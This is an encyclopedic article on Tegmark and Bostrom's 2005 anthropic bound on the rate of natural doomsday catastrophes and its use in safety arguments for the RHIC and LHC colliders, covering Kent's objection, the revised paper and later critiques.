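# Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 upper bound on the rate of doomsday catastrophes

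## Collider fears and the argument from survival, 1983–2005

On 8 December 2005, *Nature* published "Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?", a one-page communication by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. A longer version, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, appeared on the preprint server arXiv, dated ten days later. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural events that permanently end all life on a planet strike a given place no more than about once per billion years on average. This upper limit covers exogenous catastrophes, those whose frequency does not depend on human activity or technology.

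The paper grew out of a worry about particle colliders and a common answer to it, that the same collisions have happened in nature for billions of years and the Earth is still here. Tegmark and Bostrom objected to using the Earth's survival as evidence, because nobody could find themselves on a planet that had not survived. They did not dispute the count of natural collisions.

### The feared accidents

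In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos checked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, and found convincing physical reasons why it would not, as Adrian Kent recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002). The 2005 paper responded to fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In July 1999, shortly before RHIC was due to start, *Scientific American* printed a comment on its safety by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who thought that it could not credibly make a black hole and that a disaster involving a lump of "strange" matter was "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that questions spread through the media anyway. Wilczek had also compared the strange matter to ice-9, a fictional substance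 that freezes an ocean on contact, and Dar, De Rújula and Heinz suspected in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) that this comparison had set off the alarm.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report. They finished it by the end of September 1999, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), and a revised version came out in a physics journal the next year. The report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, dealt with three possible accidents.

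The reviewers dismissed the black hole scenario fastest. In this scenario, a collision packs enough energy into a small enough space to form a tiny black hole, which then swallows the matter around it until it has consumed the Earth. The reviewers used the ratio 2*GM*/*Rc*², where *M* is the mass inside a region of size *R*, *G* is Newton's constant and *c* is the speed of light. A black hole forms when the ratio reaches 1. Even assuming all the energy of a collision was squeezed into the smallest distance available, they put RHIC's ratio at no more than 10⁻²². But advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's grounds for ruling out black holes at present-day accelerators, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* also notes.

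Vacuum decay would destroy far more than the Earth. Physicists treat empty space as a medium that can exist in several states, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state is not the one with the lowest energy, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower one. Forming the wall of this bubble takes energy, while converting its interior releases energy, so a very small bubble collapses and a large enough one expands at close to the speed of light. Particles inside would have different properties, and matter as we know it could not exist there. There would be no warning, because the wall would arrive almost as soon as any signal. Calculations from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, suggest that our vacuum may be vulnerable to such decay, but the question is unsettled. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*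 (2025) urges caution about these calculations because they extrapolate to energies far beyond any experiment.

The reviewers focused mainly on strangelets. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks in addition to the up and down quarks found in ordinary matter. Theorists have suggested that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would gather a cloud of electrons and sit in the surrounding material like any other nucleus. A negatively charged one would attract a nucleus, which is positive, and absorb it. The larger lump would be positive, but it could capture electrons, turn negative again and absorb another nucleus.

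According to Dar and colleagues, the lump becomes too heavy for solid matter to hold up at about 0.3 billionths of a gram, and it falls to the centre of the Earth. Above 1.5 billionths of a gram it is bigger than an atom, and gravity and the heat motion of the surrounding matter might keep it growing even without electrical attraction. In their scenario, the process would leave a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the Earth. If the reaction ran away, it would release enough energy to make the planet's end look like a supernova.

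For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last, their most stable charge would have to be negative, and a collision between heavy nuclei would have to be able to make one. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely. Production seems especially hard because a strangelet is cold and dense while the collision is extremely hot; they mention a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace. One deliberately generous model gave a single negative strangelet, with about 20 times the mass of a proton, in 10⁴⁶ collisions, while RHIC's planned total over ten years was 2 × 10¹¹.

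### The cosmic-ray argument

The empirical case for safety is older than RHIC. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether some future accelerator might trigger vacuum decay. They looked for the answer in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. The energy available when a cosmic ray hits the upper atmosphere can reach about a thousand times what laboratory machines had achieved. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that this did not settle their question, because accelerators might one day exceed that level.

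So Hut and Rees considered the much rarer collisions in space between two of the most energetic cosmic rays. They found some 100,000 collisions at energies of 10¹¹ GeV or more in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. Those energies are about a hundred million times those of laboratory accelerators. If any of the collisions had started vacuum decay, the resulting bubble would already have reached us. No bubble has, so Hut and Rees concluded that the chance of an accelerator starting vacuum decay is negligible.

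Their figures concerned single particles, but RHIC would collide whole nuclei. Hut extended the work to heavy nuclei in 1984, and Jaffe and colleagues later updated it, estimating that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC energies or above had occurred in our past light cone. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that the machine would ever trigger vacuum decay. The limit weakens to 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for nuclei as heavy as gold, which are much scarcer in cosmic rays. The collision count is probably far too low. According to *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023), the number of the most energetic collisions at the sites that produce cosmic rays is tens of orders of magnitude higher than the usual estimates for open space.

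The reviewers used the Moon to assess the risk from strangelets. Cosmic rays that reach the Earth mostly hit light nuclei in the atmosphere, which are poor material for making strange matter, but the Moon's surface is bare rock containing plenty of iron. Iron nuclei from space strike iron nuclei in that rock about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second, at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. Over five billion years this comes to about 10²⁸ such collisions, and 2 × 10²² at the full energy of RHIC, yet the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

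Dar and colleagues saw a possible gap here. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, anything the collision makes flies onward at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up on the next nucleus it hits. RHIC's two beams collide head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly enough to survive. Cosmic rays that collide head-on in space are a closer match. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in the gas that forms new stars and would later convert the stars into strange matter, in outbursts resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years. Dar and colleagues therefore concluded that the chance of making a slow, dangerous strangelet is below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision.

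Before Tegmark and Bostrom wrote, there was already a dispute over how much such limits should reassure the public. The first version of the Brookhaven review had treated the cosmic-ray limits as reassuring on their own. The reviewers withdrew that claim after Kent argued that the limits were too weak to offer reassurance about an accident that would kill everyone. Their revised text relies mainly on theory, but they conceded that theory alone could not provide a compelling limit on vacuum decay, so for that risk they relied on the cosmic-ray record. They summarized Hut and Rees as arguing that "our existence is evidence" that no vacuum transition has taken place in our past light cone.

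### The objection

That statement is literally true, since we would not be here if a bubble had reached us. But the further inference that such bubbles are rare is sound only if we could have observed a different result.

Suppose a universe starts with a million young planets suited to life, and catastrophes sterilize half of the surviving planets every 500 million years. About 2,000 would be left after 4.5 billion years. Any intelligent beings who evolved on those planets and studied their past would find no sterilizing event in it. Beings in a perfectly safe universe would find the same, so neither group could tell from their own planet's survival how dangerous their universe is.

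Tegmark and Bostrom gave an extreme example in *Nature*. If intelligent observers need at least 4.6 billion years to arise, they wrote, the Earth's survival for that long does not let us reject, even at 99% confidence, the hypothesis that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilized every 1,000 years. In the longer version they give the figure as 10,000 years and add that, on this hypothesis, our planet has simply been extremely lucky and its prospects are bleak. Past luck would not protect it, and at an average of one event per 1,000 years, the chance of sterilization in the next century would be nearly one in ten.

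The hypothesis requires a very large universe. At one event per 1,000 years, a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is one in a number about two million digits long. The visible universe holds only some 10²¹ stars. Unless there are vastly more planets than we can see, the hypothesis predicts that nobody would exist, and our existence would count heavily against it. Bostrom had spelled out this condition in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). In its opening chapter, *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, he argues that the evolution of intelligent life on Earth cannot tell us whether such life is common or rare, provided it would have evolved somewhere in either case. Critics have since contested the broader claim that survival is such poor evidence.

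The objection weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. People could in principle be alive to notice that the Moon had become strange matter, so its survival carries information that the Earth's may not, unless the destruction of one would have destroyed the other. Vacuum decay allows no such observers, because a bubble that destroyed another part of the universe would become visible only at the moment it destroyed us. The Brookhaven reviewers had also found theory insufficient for this accident, so their case depended most on the record of survival where the selection problem was worst.

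### Where the idea and the paper came from

The general idea goes back to the cosmologist Brandon Carter, who argued in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974) that what we can expect to observe is "restricted by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers". One of his examples, taken from the physicist Robert Dicke, is the age of the universe. Much earlier, there were no heavy elements to make living things from, and much later, few stars will still shine strongly, so observers should expect to find the universe about as old as a typical star gets.

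Bostrom's book turned this into a general question about evidence. He starts with a fishing net. If the net cannot hold fish shorter than six inches, we can learn nothing about smaller fish from a catch of a hundred that are all longer than that. An observation selection effect is the same sort of bias, but it arises because observers can only observe situations compatible with their own existence. More data of the same kind would not help, because every intelligent species in the cosmos would answer yes if we could ask whether intelligent life had evolved on its planet.

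Tegmark and Bostrom thank Paul Davies, Charles Harper, Andrei Linde and the John Templeton Foundation for the workshop where they began the work. This was very probably a symposium on the multiverse and string theory, held at Stanford on 19–21 March 2005 according to *Retroduction, Multiverse Hypotheses and Their Testability*, a paper based on one of the talks. The John Templeton Foundation's *HAI Multiverse and String Theory 2005* (2005) lists Davies and Linde as chairs, and Tegmark, Bostrom and Carter were among the participants. The theories discussed there suited the argument because they allow for a universe far larger than the part we can see.

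Bostrom's affiliation on the *Nature* paper was the Future of Humanity Institute, a new research group in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's final report, confirms that Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years. The money came from a small part of James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to Oxford, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. An early web page listed global catastrophic risks first among the institute's research programmes, including questions about how probable such disasters are and what methods are needed to study them.

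## The calculation of December 2005 and its correction

To get around the selection effect, Tegmark and Bostrom needed a fact about the Earth that, unlike its survival, would usually differ for observers in a dangerous universe. They chose the date of its formation, about 9.1 billion years (Gyr) after the Big Bang. That is late, since many planets are billions of years older. If sterilizing events were frequent, few places would last long enough to produce a late planet with observers, so nearly all observers would live on early ones.

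### The derivation

If sterilizing events strike any given place at random, at a constant average rate of 1/τ, the chance that the place escapes them for a time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). The catastrophe timescale τ is the average wait between events. If τ is 1 Gyr, about 37% of places survive for 1 Gyr and 14% for 2 Gyr.

Let *f*(*t*ₚ) be the rate at which habitable planets would form at time *t*ₚ after the Big Bang if there were no such catastrophes. Observers appear on a planet a time *t*ₒ after it forms. They can exist only if their location has escaped catastrophe from the Big Bang until *t*ₚ + *t*ₒ, which has probability e^(−(*t*ₚ + *t*ₒ)/τ).

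Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve. The Earth took 4.6 Gyr, but that is one case. Fortunately the exponential splits into two factors, e^(−*t*ₚ/τ) and e^(−*t*ₒ/τ), and the second has nothing to do with when the planet formed. Averaging over every possible *t*ₒ therefore cuts the number of observers on early and late planets in the same proportion and leaves their shares unchanged. The formation times that observers see follow the distribution

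*f*\*(*t*ₚ) ∝ *f*(*t*ₚ) × e^(−*t*ₚ/τ),

rescaled so that the total is one. This works only if evolution takes equally long, on average, on early and late planets.

Suppose, for illustration, that habitable planets form only at 5 Gyr and 9.1 Gyr, in equal numbers. The places where the later planets form must escape catastrophe for an extra 4.1 Gyr. If τ is 10 Gyr, the chance of that is 66%, so late planets have 66 observers for every 100 on early ones, or about 40% of all observers. If τ is 1 Gyr, the chance is 1.7%, and late planets have about 1.6% of all observers. Anyone living on a late planet therefore has a reason to doubt that τ is as short as 1 Gyr.

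### The planet data and the limits

For the real formation history, Tegmark and Bostrom used a model of the Milky Way's thin disc, the flat layer of stars that includes the Sun, from Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson's *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life* (2004). For each time and each distance from the centre of the galaxy, the model multiplies the rate of star formation by three probabilities. The first depends on the supply of heavy elements. Earth-sized planets don't form if the supply is too low, and if it is too high, giant planets tend to form, move inwards and destroy the small ones. The second is the chance that life survives nearby supernovae for 4 billion years. The third is the chance that enough time has passed for complex life to evolve, which Lineweaver and colleagues assumed takes 4 ± 1 billion years.

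The most promising stars lay in a ring between about 23,000 and 29,000 light years from the centre and had formed between 8 and 4 billion years ago. About 75% of the stars suited to complex life were older than the Sun. When time for evolution was not required, the figure dropped to about 30%.

That difference matters because the derivation already accounts for evolution time separately. Planet counts that also include the evolution-time requirement would exclude young planets twice and make the limit look stronger than it is. Tegmark and Bostrom say their curve allows for heavy elements, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, but they do not say whether it includes evolution time.

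For each value of τ, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated the probability of a formation time of 9.1 Gyr or later. It falls to 5% when τ is 2.5 Gyr, to 1% at 1.6 Gyr and to 0.1% at 1.1 Gyr. They therefore ruled out shorter values of τ than these at 95%, 99% and 99.9% confidence, respectively. The headline figure of one event per billion years comes from rounding the 1.1 Gyr limit.

The percentages are easy to misread. If τ were 1.1 Gyr, only one observer in 1,000 would find that their planet had formed as late as ours. It does not follow that the probability of τ being shorter than 1.1 Gyr is one in 1,000, since that also depends on how plausible a short τ was to begin with. The philosopher Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, compares this with a medical test. Suppose fewer than 1% of people with a disease test negative. A negative result then "rules out" the disease at 99% confidence,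 but a doctor who was almost certain of the diagnosis beforehand may still think it likely. (Thomas also counts the Earth's survival as evidence, and so gets a 95% limit of 4.5 Gyr.)

The limit also works in one direction only. The Earth's formation time fits perfectly well with a universe in which sterilizing events never happen.

### How solid the number is

Tegmark and Bostrom listed four sources of error. They treated the catastrophe rate as constant, although it might vary by roughly 10% over the relevant period. The assumptions behind the planet data could shift the results by 20%. If the supply of cosmic rays differs from place to place, the risk from them will also differ slightly. And the amount of matter that cosmic rays can hit varies by about 10% between regions a billion light years across, which would change the risk of triggered vacuum decay by a similar amount. They concluded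 that a more careful calculation might change the limits "by a factor of order unity", but that the rate would still be tiny on human and even geological timescales.

If the derivation holds, this is right on human timescales. At the limit of one catastrophe per 1.1 billion years, the chance of sterilization in the next century is about one in 11 million.

In the conclusions of the arXiv paper, Tegmark and Bostrom go further and write that an exogenous catastrophe is "highly unlikely" to annihilate life on Earth in the next billion years. The bound does not support this without some other reason to think that τ is far above the 95% limit of 2.5 Gyr. At that limit, the chance of annihilation within a billion years is 33%, and if τ is 1.1 Gyr, it is about 60%. The chance falls to 1% only when τ reaches about 100 Gyr, and the Earth's formation time is weak evidence for distinguishing such a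 value from a much shorter one. In the toy case, the later planets have 40% of observers when τ is 10 Gyr and 49% when it is 100 Gyr.

The planet data have held up better than one might expect, given how much astronomers have learned about planets since 2004. Newer work has mostly raised estimates of the typical planet's age. Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2016), in *Terrestrial planets across space and time*, put the mean age of rocky planets in the nearby universe at about 7 Gyr around Sun-like stars and 8 Gyr around small red ones. For Sun-like stars, this is a billion years more than Lineweaver estimated in 2001. Zackrisson and colleagues attribute the difference largely to Lineweaver's assumption that stars poorer in heavy elements than the Sun seldom have rocky planets. The 2004 model makes the same assumption. It is still in use, and Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026),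 in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, adopted it for their simulations of galaxies to make comparison with earlier work easier.

The 2004 model also left out the thick disc, an older population of stars, because these stars were thought to contain too few heavy elements to have many rocky planets. But *Beyond the Drake Equation* (Madau 2023) cites a thick-disc star about 11 Gyr old with five planets, and *Shaping Galactic Habitability* (2025) describes habitable planets forming in two clumps, one for each disc. In Madau's reconstruction of the Sun's neighbourhood, about a third of all stars are more than 9 Gyr old, and the Solar System is younger than 77% of the rocky planets at temperatures suitable for liquid water.

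The more planets formed early, the more surprising Earth's late formation would be in a dangerous universe, and the stronger the bound. Madau describes the local history of star formation as four bursts, centred 10, 5.5, 2 and 0.7 Gyr ago, each with its own width and height. If this curve replaces the 2004 data and the planet counts do not allow for evolution time, the calculation gives limits of about 3.6, 1.9 and 1.2 Gyr instead of 2.5, 1.6 and 1.1. The strictest limit changes little because τ appears in an exponent. In the toy case, doubling the number of early planets raises the 99.9% limit only from 0.59 to 0.66 Gyr.

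Planets that have yet to form make little difference either. Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, found that the Earth formed later than about 80% of the Earth-like planets that exist now, but earlier than at least 92% of all that will ever exist, if the gas around galaxies keeps forming stars. These future planets count, because the derivation covers observers at any date. But if τ were near 1 Gyr, so few places would survive long enough to form new planets that including them hardly affects the 99.9% limit.

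Supernovae may matter less than the 2004 model assumed. Lineweaver and colleagues had to guess how much danger from supernovae life could survive. They based their scale on the Earth's own exposure and called the scale "somewhat arbitrary". Barnes and colleagues estimate that a supernova must explode within about one light year of a planet to kill everything on it. In a galaxy like ours, this would happen to a given planet roughly once in 10,000 Gyr. If so, supernovae removed few early planets from the count, which again makes the Earth look later relative to other planets.

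### Kent's objection

Eight days after publication, Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, raised a more serious error than any of those listed. In a comment posted on 16 December, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) wrote that the argument contained "a fundamental error which invalidates their conclusions".

The problem is the factor e^(−*t*ₚ/τ), which covers the time before the planet existed. An asteroid cannot hit a planet that has not formed, and a supernova cannot sterilize one that has no life yet. A black hole or a dangerous strangelet that passed through before the Solar System formed would probably not have remained nearby until it did. Tegmark and Bostrom had also listed hostile robots that colonize space, and Kent thought these more likely to target existing planets than "to lurk for aeons" where one might later form.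 For all such dangers, the risk to a planet begins when it forms. Its chance of lasting 4.6 Gyr is then the same whenever it formed, so its formation time carries no information about τ.

In the toy case, both groups of planets now face the danger only for the 4.6 Gyr that observers take to evolve. If τ is 1 Gyr, 1% of the planets in each group last that long, and if τ is 10 Gyr, 63% do. Either way, each group supplies half of the observers, so someone on a late planet can conclude nothing about τ.

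The original text had blurred this distinction. The example in *Nature* was a cosmic neighbourhood that something keeps sterilizing, while the derivation began with planets that "get randomly sterilized or destroyed". The disputed factor is right when an event prevents habitable planets from ever forming in that place again, but wrong when the event destroys a planet and leaves the surrounding space fit for new ones. Kent allowed for the first kind of danger, but thought it implausible as a general description of catastrophes.

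Kent, who had also disputed the paper's figure for the risk from colliders, withdrew the comment on 18 December. The notice that replaced it, Kent (2005), *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, gives no reason and promises that "a revised version will appear in due course". The notice was still the latest version on arXiv in April 2025, so the revision seems never to have appeared there. Tegmark and Bostrom changed their paper to meet Kent's objection, so the withdrawal is no evidence that Kent gave it up.

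### The revised paper

Tegmark and Bostrom posted their first arXiv version on the day the *Nature* communication came out. The manuscript of the second version has the same date as Kent's withdrawal, and they posted it three days later. In it, they thank Kent and no longer rely on the Earth's formation time for every danger.

For black holes and strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom considered objects whose destruction we could have survived to observe. The seven other planets of the Solar System have each existed for about 4.6 Gyr, or 32 Gyr in total, and none has become a black hole or a ball of strange matter. If each planet faced the same independent risk, with a τ of 4.7 Gyr, the chance that all seven would have survived is only 1 in 1,000. Old stars extend the test if the same dangers can destroy a star. At an average rate of once per Gyr for each star, only 1 in 22,000 of the stars formed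 10 Gyr ago would still be shining, but such stars are common.

This evidence was not entirely new. In the supplement to the *Nature* communication, dated October 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom had already noted that the formation-time bound covers black holes and strangelets if one destroyed planet releases particles that destroy its neighbours, in a chain reaction that leaves the region permanently sterile. Otherwise, they wrote, the survival of the other planets gives "comparable limits". The communication mentions those planets too, but only to tighten a bound it had already applied to every exogenous catastrophe. After Kent's comment, the planets' survival, previously a supporting point, became the main argument for bounding two of the three collider dangers. The abstract of the revised paper keeps the headline figure but bases it on "planetary age distributions" as well as on the Earth's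 late formation.

Asteroid impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts needed no new argument, because astronomers can measure how often they happen without any selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom had relied on planet data that were meant to include such measurements.

That left vacuum decay, for which the formation-time argument still holds. A bubble of new vacuum destroys existing planets and the space where later ones could have formed. If such a bubble had swept through this region 8 Gyr after the Big Bang, the Earth would never have existed. The later a planet forms, the longer its region must have escaped decay beforehand, so the factor e^(−*t*ₚ/τ) belongs in the formula.

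The revised paper also includes a sharper version, which Tegmark and Bostrom credit to the astrophysicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé. Suppose bubbles start at random, at a constant rate per unit of volume and time. A place is still intact at time *t* only if no bubble has started in its past light cone. The cone stretches back a time *t*, and its width in each of the three spatial dimensions also grows roughly in proportion to *t*, so its spacetime volume grows as *t*⁴. The chance that the place is still intact becomes e^(−(*t*/τ)⁴), which falls far more steeply at late times than e^(−*t*/τ).

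This expression no longer splits into separate factors, so evolution time does not cancel and a value has to be assumed for it. If observers take 4.6 Gyr to evolve on both groups of planets in the toy case, a τ of 10 Gyr gives the later group about 6% of observers, instead of the 40% given by the simple formula. The 99.9% limit on τ rises from 0.59 to 7.9 Gyr.

In this calculation, the danger to any one place grows with time because bubbles can arrive from an ever larger region, so a longer τ does not mean a safer present. At the 7.9 Gyr limit, bubbles would reach a given place today at a rate of about 2.7 per Gyr, compared with 1.7 per Gyr at the limit from the simple formula.

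## What the bound implies for particle colliders

Tegmark and Bostrom's limit covers natural catastrophes, so they extended it to colliders by comparing how often the dangerous collisions would happen in nature and in colliders. If some kind of collision can destroy the Earth, each one has the same small chance of doing so, whether it happens in space or in a laboratory. If nature produces 1,000 such collisions for every one in a collider, the natural risk is 1,000 times the collider's. With at most one natural catastrophe per billion years, or 10⁻⁹ a year, the risk from colliders would then be at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10³ = 10⁻¹² a year, or one in a trillion.

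Tegmark and Bostrom took the factor of "at the very least" 1,000 from the Brookhaven review. They also stated that the step is valid only if nature produces events equivalent to those in the experiments, and does so more often. The limit would not apply to a collider that made something with no natural counterpart, however rare natural catastrophes were.

### How far nature outpaces the machine

For vacuum decay, a ratio of 1,000 is very cautious. The counts in Jaffe and colleagues' paper imply more than 10²⁶ natural collisions between iron nuclei, averaged over time, for each collision at RHIC. If only nuclei as heavy as gold count, the ratio is still more than 10¹⁶.

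The risk from strangelets is harder to bound, because the bound depends on which natural collisions resemble those at RHIC. If iron nuclei colliding at the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator are a fair substitute, the Moon's survival limits the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If the iron nuclei must collide at RHIC's full energy, the limit weakens to 10⁻⁵. For gold striking iron at that energy, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit.

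In a comment of December 2005, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objected that under the most cautious assumptions the review supports a factor of only 10, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. The preprint of the review states neither factor outright. Jaffe and colleagues considered the cautious assumptions unlikely, but Kent replied that nobody had shown their probability to be much smaller than 10⁻¹², which the lower limit would require.

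This is too strict if the factor of 10 holds under the cautious assumptions. If those assumptions had a 1% chance of being right, they would add 1% of 10⁻¹⁰, or 10⁻¹², to the limit, which only doubles it.

Kent's demand makes more sense given a worse possibility, which the reviewers conceded. A strangelet might last more than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest near the collider and start growing, yet decay long before the gas around it could form a star. The survival of stars would then be no evidence against this danger. If, in addition, only gold nuclei at RHIC's energies could make strangelets, and only slow ones, the Moon's survival would be no evidence either. Jaffe and colleagues called such assumptions bizarre or contrived, and pointed out that they remove evidence of safety without making a disaster more likely. But they admitted that, in the worst case, observation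 alone gives no fully satisfactory limit.

Tegmark and Bostrom kept the factor of 1,000 in their revised paper.

### What risk would be acceptable

They also kept the description of 10⁻¹² as "reassuringly small", which Kent had called highly contentious for an event that would kill everyone and prevent all future generations from living.

In 2002, Kent had worked out a stricter standard from British rules for nuclear waste, under which a risk above 10⁻⁶ a year of killing about five people was unacceptable. If each death in a global catastrophe counts at least as much, the acceptable risk of killing six billion people is well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent then assumed that ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, might inhabit the Earth for another billion years. Counting those 10¹⁷ lives lowers the threshold to 10⁻²² a year. Tegmark and Bostrom's figure is a thousand times the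 first threshold and ten billion times the second.

Their figure is an upper limit, and the true risk may be zero. Kent accepted this but argued that if an upper limit is the only reassurance we have, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high.

The bound of 10⁻¹² a year for colliders is far below the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity, which Kent put at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. Some people prefer to compare artificial risks with natural ones in this way, but Kent pointed out that an unavoidable danger does not normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on others. Kent also granted that the benefits of an experiment might justify a risk that is not negligible. Physicists would then have to argue that the benefits were worth the risk, rather than that the risk was too small to matter.

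### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, took the worry about assumptions further. All three worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. They argued that a calculated risk is only the risk if the reasoning behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe, *A* means that the argument is sound, and ¬*A* means that it is not, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

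The first term is the reported risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw. If the reported risk is one in a billion, and the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw are each one in 1,000, the first term is about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻⁶. The total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk. If the reported risk were 10⁻¹², the total would still be about one in a million.

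Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They also note that Dar and colleagues' strangelet argument takes about 30 steps. A one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of error, far more than the risk the argument was meant to establish.

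RHIC is the main example of how a flaw in a safety argument can go unnoticed. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect in its safety case. Their corrected figure of 10⁻¹² depends on anthropic reasoning, a complex model of planet formation and the Brookhaven analysis. Kent's discovery of an error in the correction is an even better example of such a flaw.

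The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument does not create a danger, so if dangerous strangelets cannot exist, the risk from them is zero however bad the argument was. Ord and colleagues conceded that we have very little idea what value to use for this probability, but thought this a reason for caution. As an illustration for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it bold to assume this without an argument.

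The formula cannot be used to calculate how dangerous a collider is, but it shows why a second, independent safety argument may be more reassuring than an even smaller probability from the first. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem for courts, and reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough for such a number to be the whole risk, which also includes the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong.

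### CERN's safety review

The LHC was due to start in 2008 and to collide protons at about 70 times RHIC's energy per pair of colliding particles, so the factor of 1,000, taken from a review of RHIC, could not simply be carried over. CERN asked five physicists, including Mangano, for a new assessment. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic-ray collisions across the visible Universe had already equalled 10³¹ complete LHC programmes.

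The review repeated Hut and Rees's argument that, because the Universe still exists, cosmic rays do not trigger vacuum decay and the LHC would not either. Tegmark and Bostrom had questioned this inference, but the review does not cite their paper.

A collider catastrophe remains very unlikely after correcting for observer selection. Tegmark and Bostrom's 99.9% confidence limit allows an average of about 12 vacuum-decay bubbles to reach any given place in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Natural collisions over that time are equivalent to about 10³¹ LHC programmes, so the chance that one whole programme would start a bubble is roughly 12 divided by 10³¹, or 10⁻³⁰. This assumes that the natural collisions are equivalent to the LHC's, but the chance would still be tiny if their count were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

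Black holes needed a different argument. The LHC could not make them according to Einstein's theory of gravity, but it could according to some theories with extra dimensions of space. Physicists expect such tiny black holes to evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this process directly, so Ellis and colleagues also considered what would happen if the black holes were stable.

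Dar and colleagues' point about slow strangelets also applies to black holes. An electrically neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it could pass right through the Earth. Some made at the LHC could be slower than the 11.2 km/s needed to escape the Earth's gravity, so they would stay and might grow. The Earth's long exposure to cosmic rays is poor evidence about these slow products, even without the selection effect.

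Ellis and colleagues closed this gap with white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, they would have consumed these stars long before the stars reached their known ages. In theories where black holes grow too slowly for this test, the Earth would also survive for billions of years. We could have lived to see distant white dwarfs destroyed, so their survival is real evidence.

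Ord and colleagues praised how each of these arguments covers the case where the previous one fails. Black holes made in a collider should decay. If they do not, most should carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones made by cosmic rays, without ill effect. If they are both stable and neutral, the survival of the dense stars still limits how dangerous they could be. Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought that the review should not settle the question.

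For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could use results from RHIC, which are evidence that does not depend on anything having survived. The particles RHIC produced matched a simple model of a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, in which most strangelets would melt. By the same model, the chance that the LHC's entire heavy-ion programme would make even one ordinary nucleus of ten protons and neutrons was about 10⁻¹³, and a strangelet of that size should be even harder to make.

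### A break-even sum

The bound entered the public argument about the LHC in spring 2008. On 21 March, opponents of the collider asked a court in Honolulu to halt the project until CERN produced a safety report and an environmental assessment (*Law Vs Law*, 2008). Within the next few weeks, Sandberg discussed the lawsuit in *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Sandberg thought that if the Moon had imploded, the radiation would probably have killed everything on Earth, so the Moon's survival would be subject to the selection effect too. Sandberg then presented Tegmark and Bostrom's limit as "good news".

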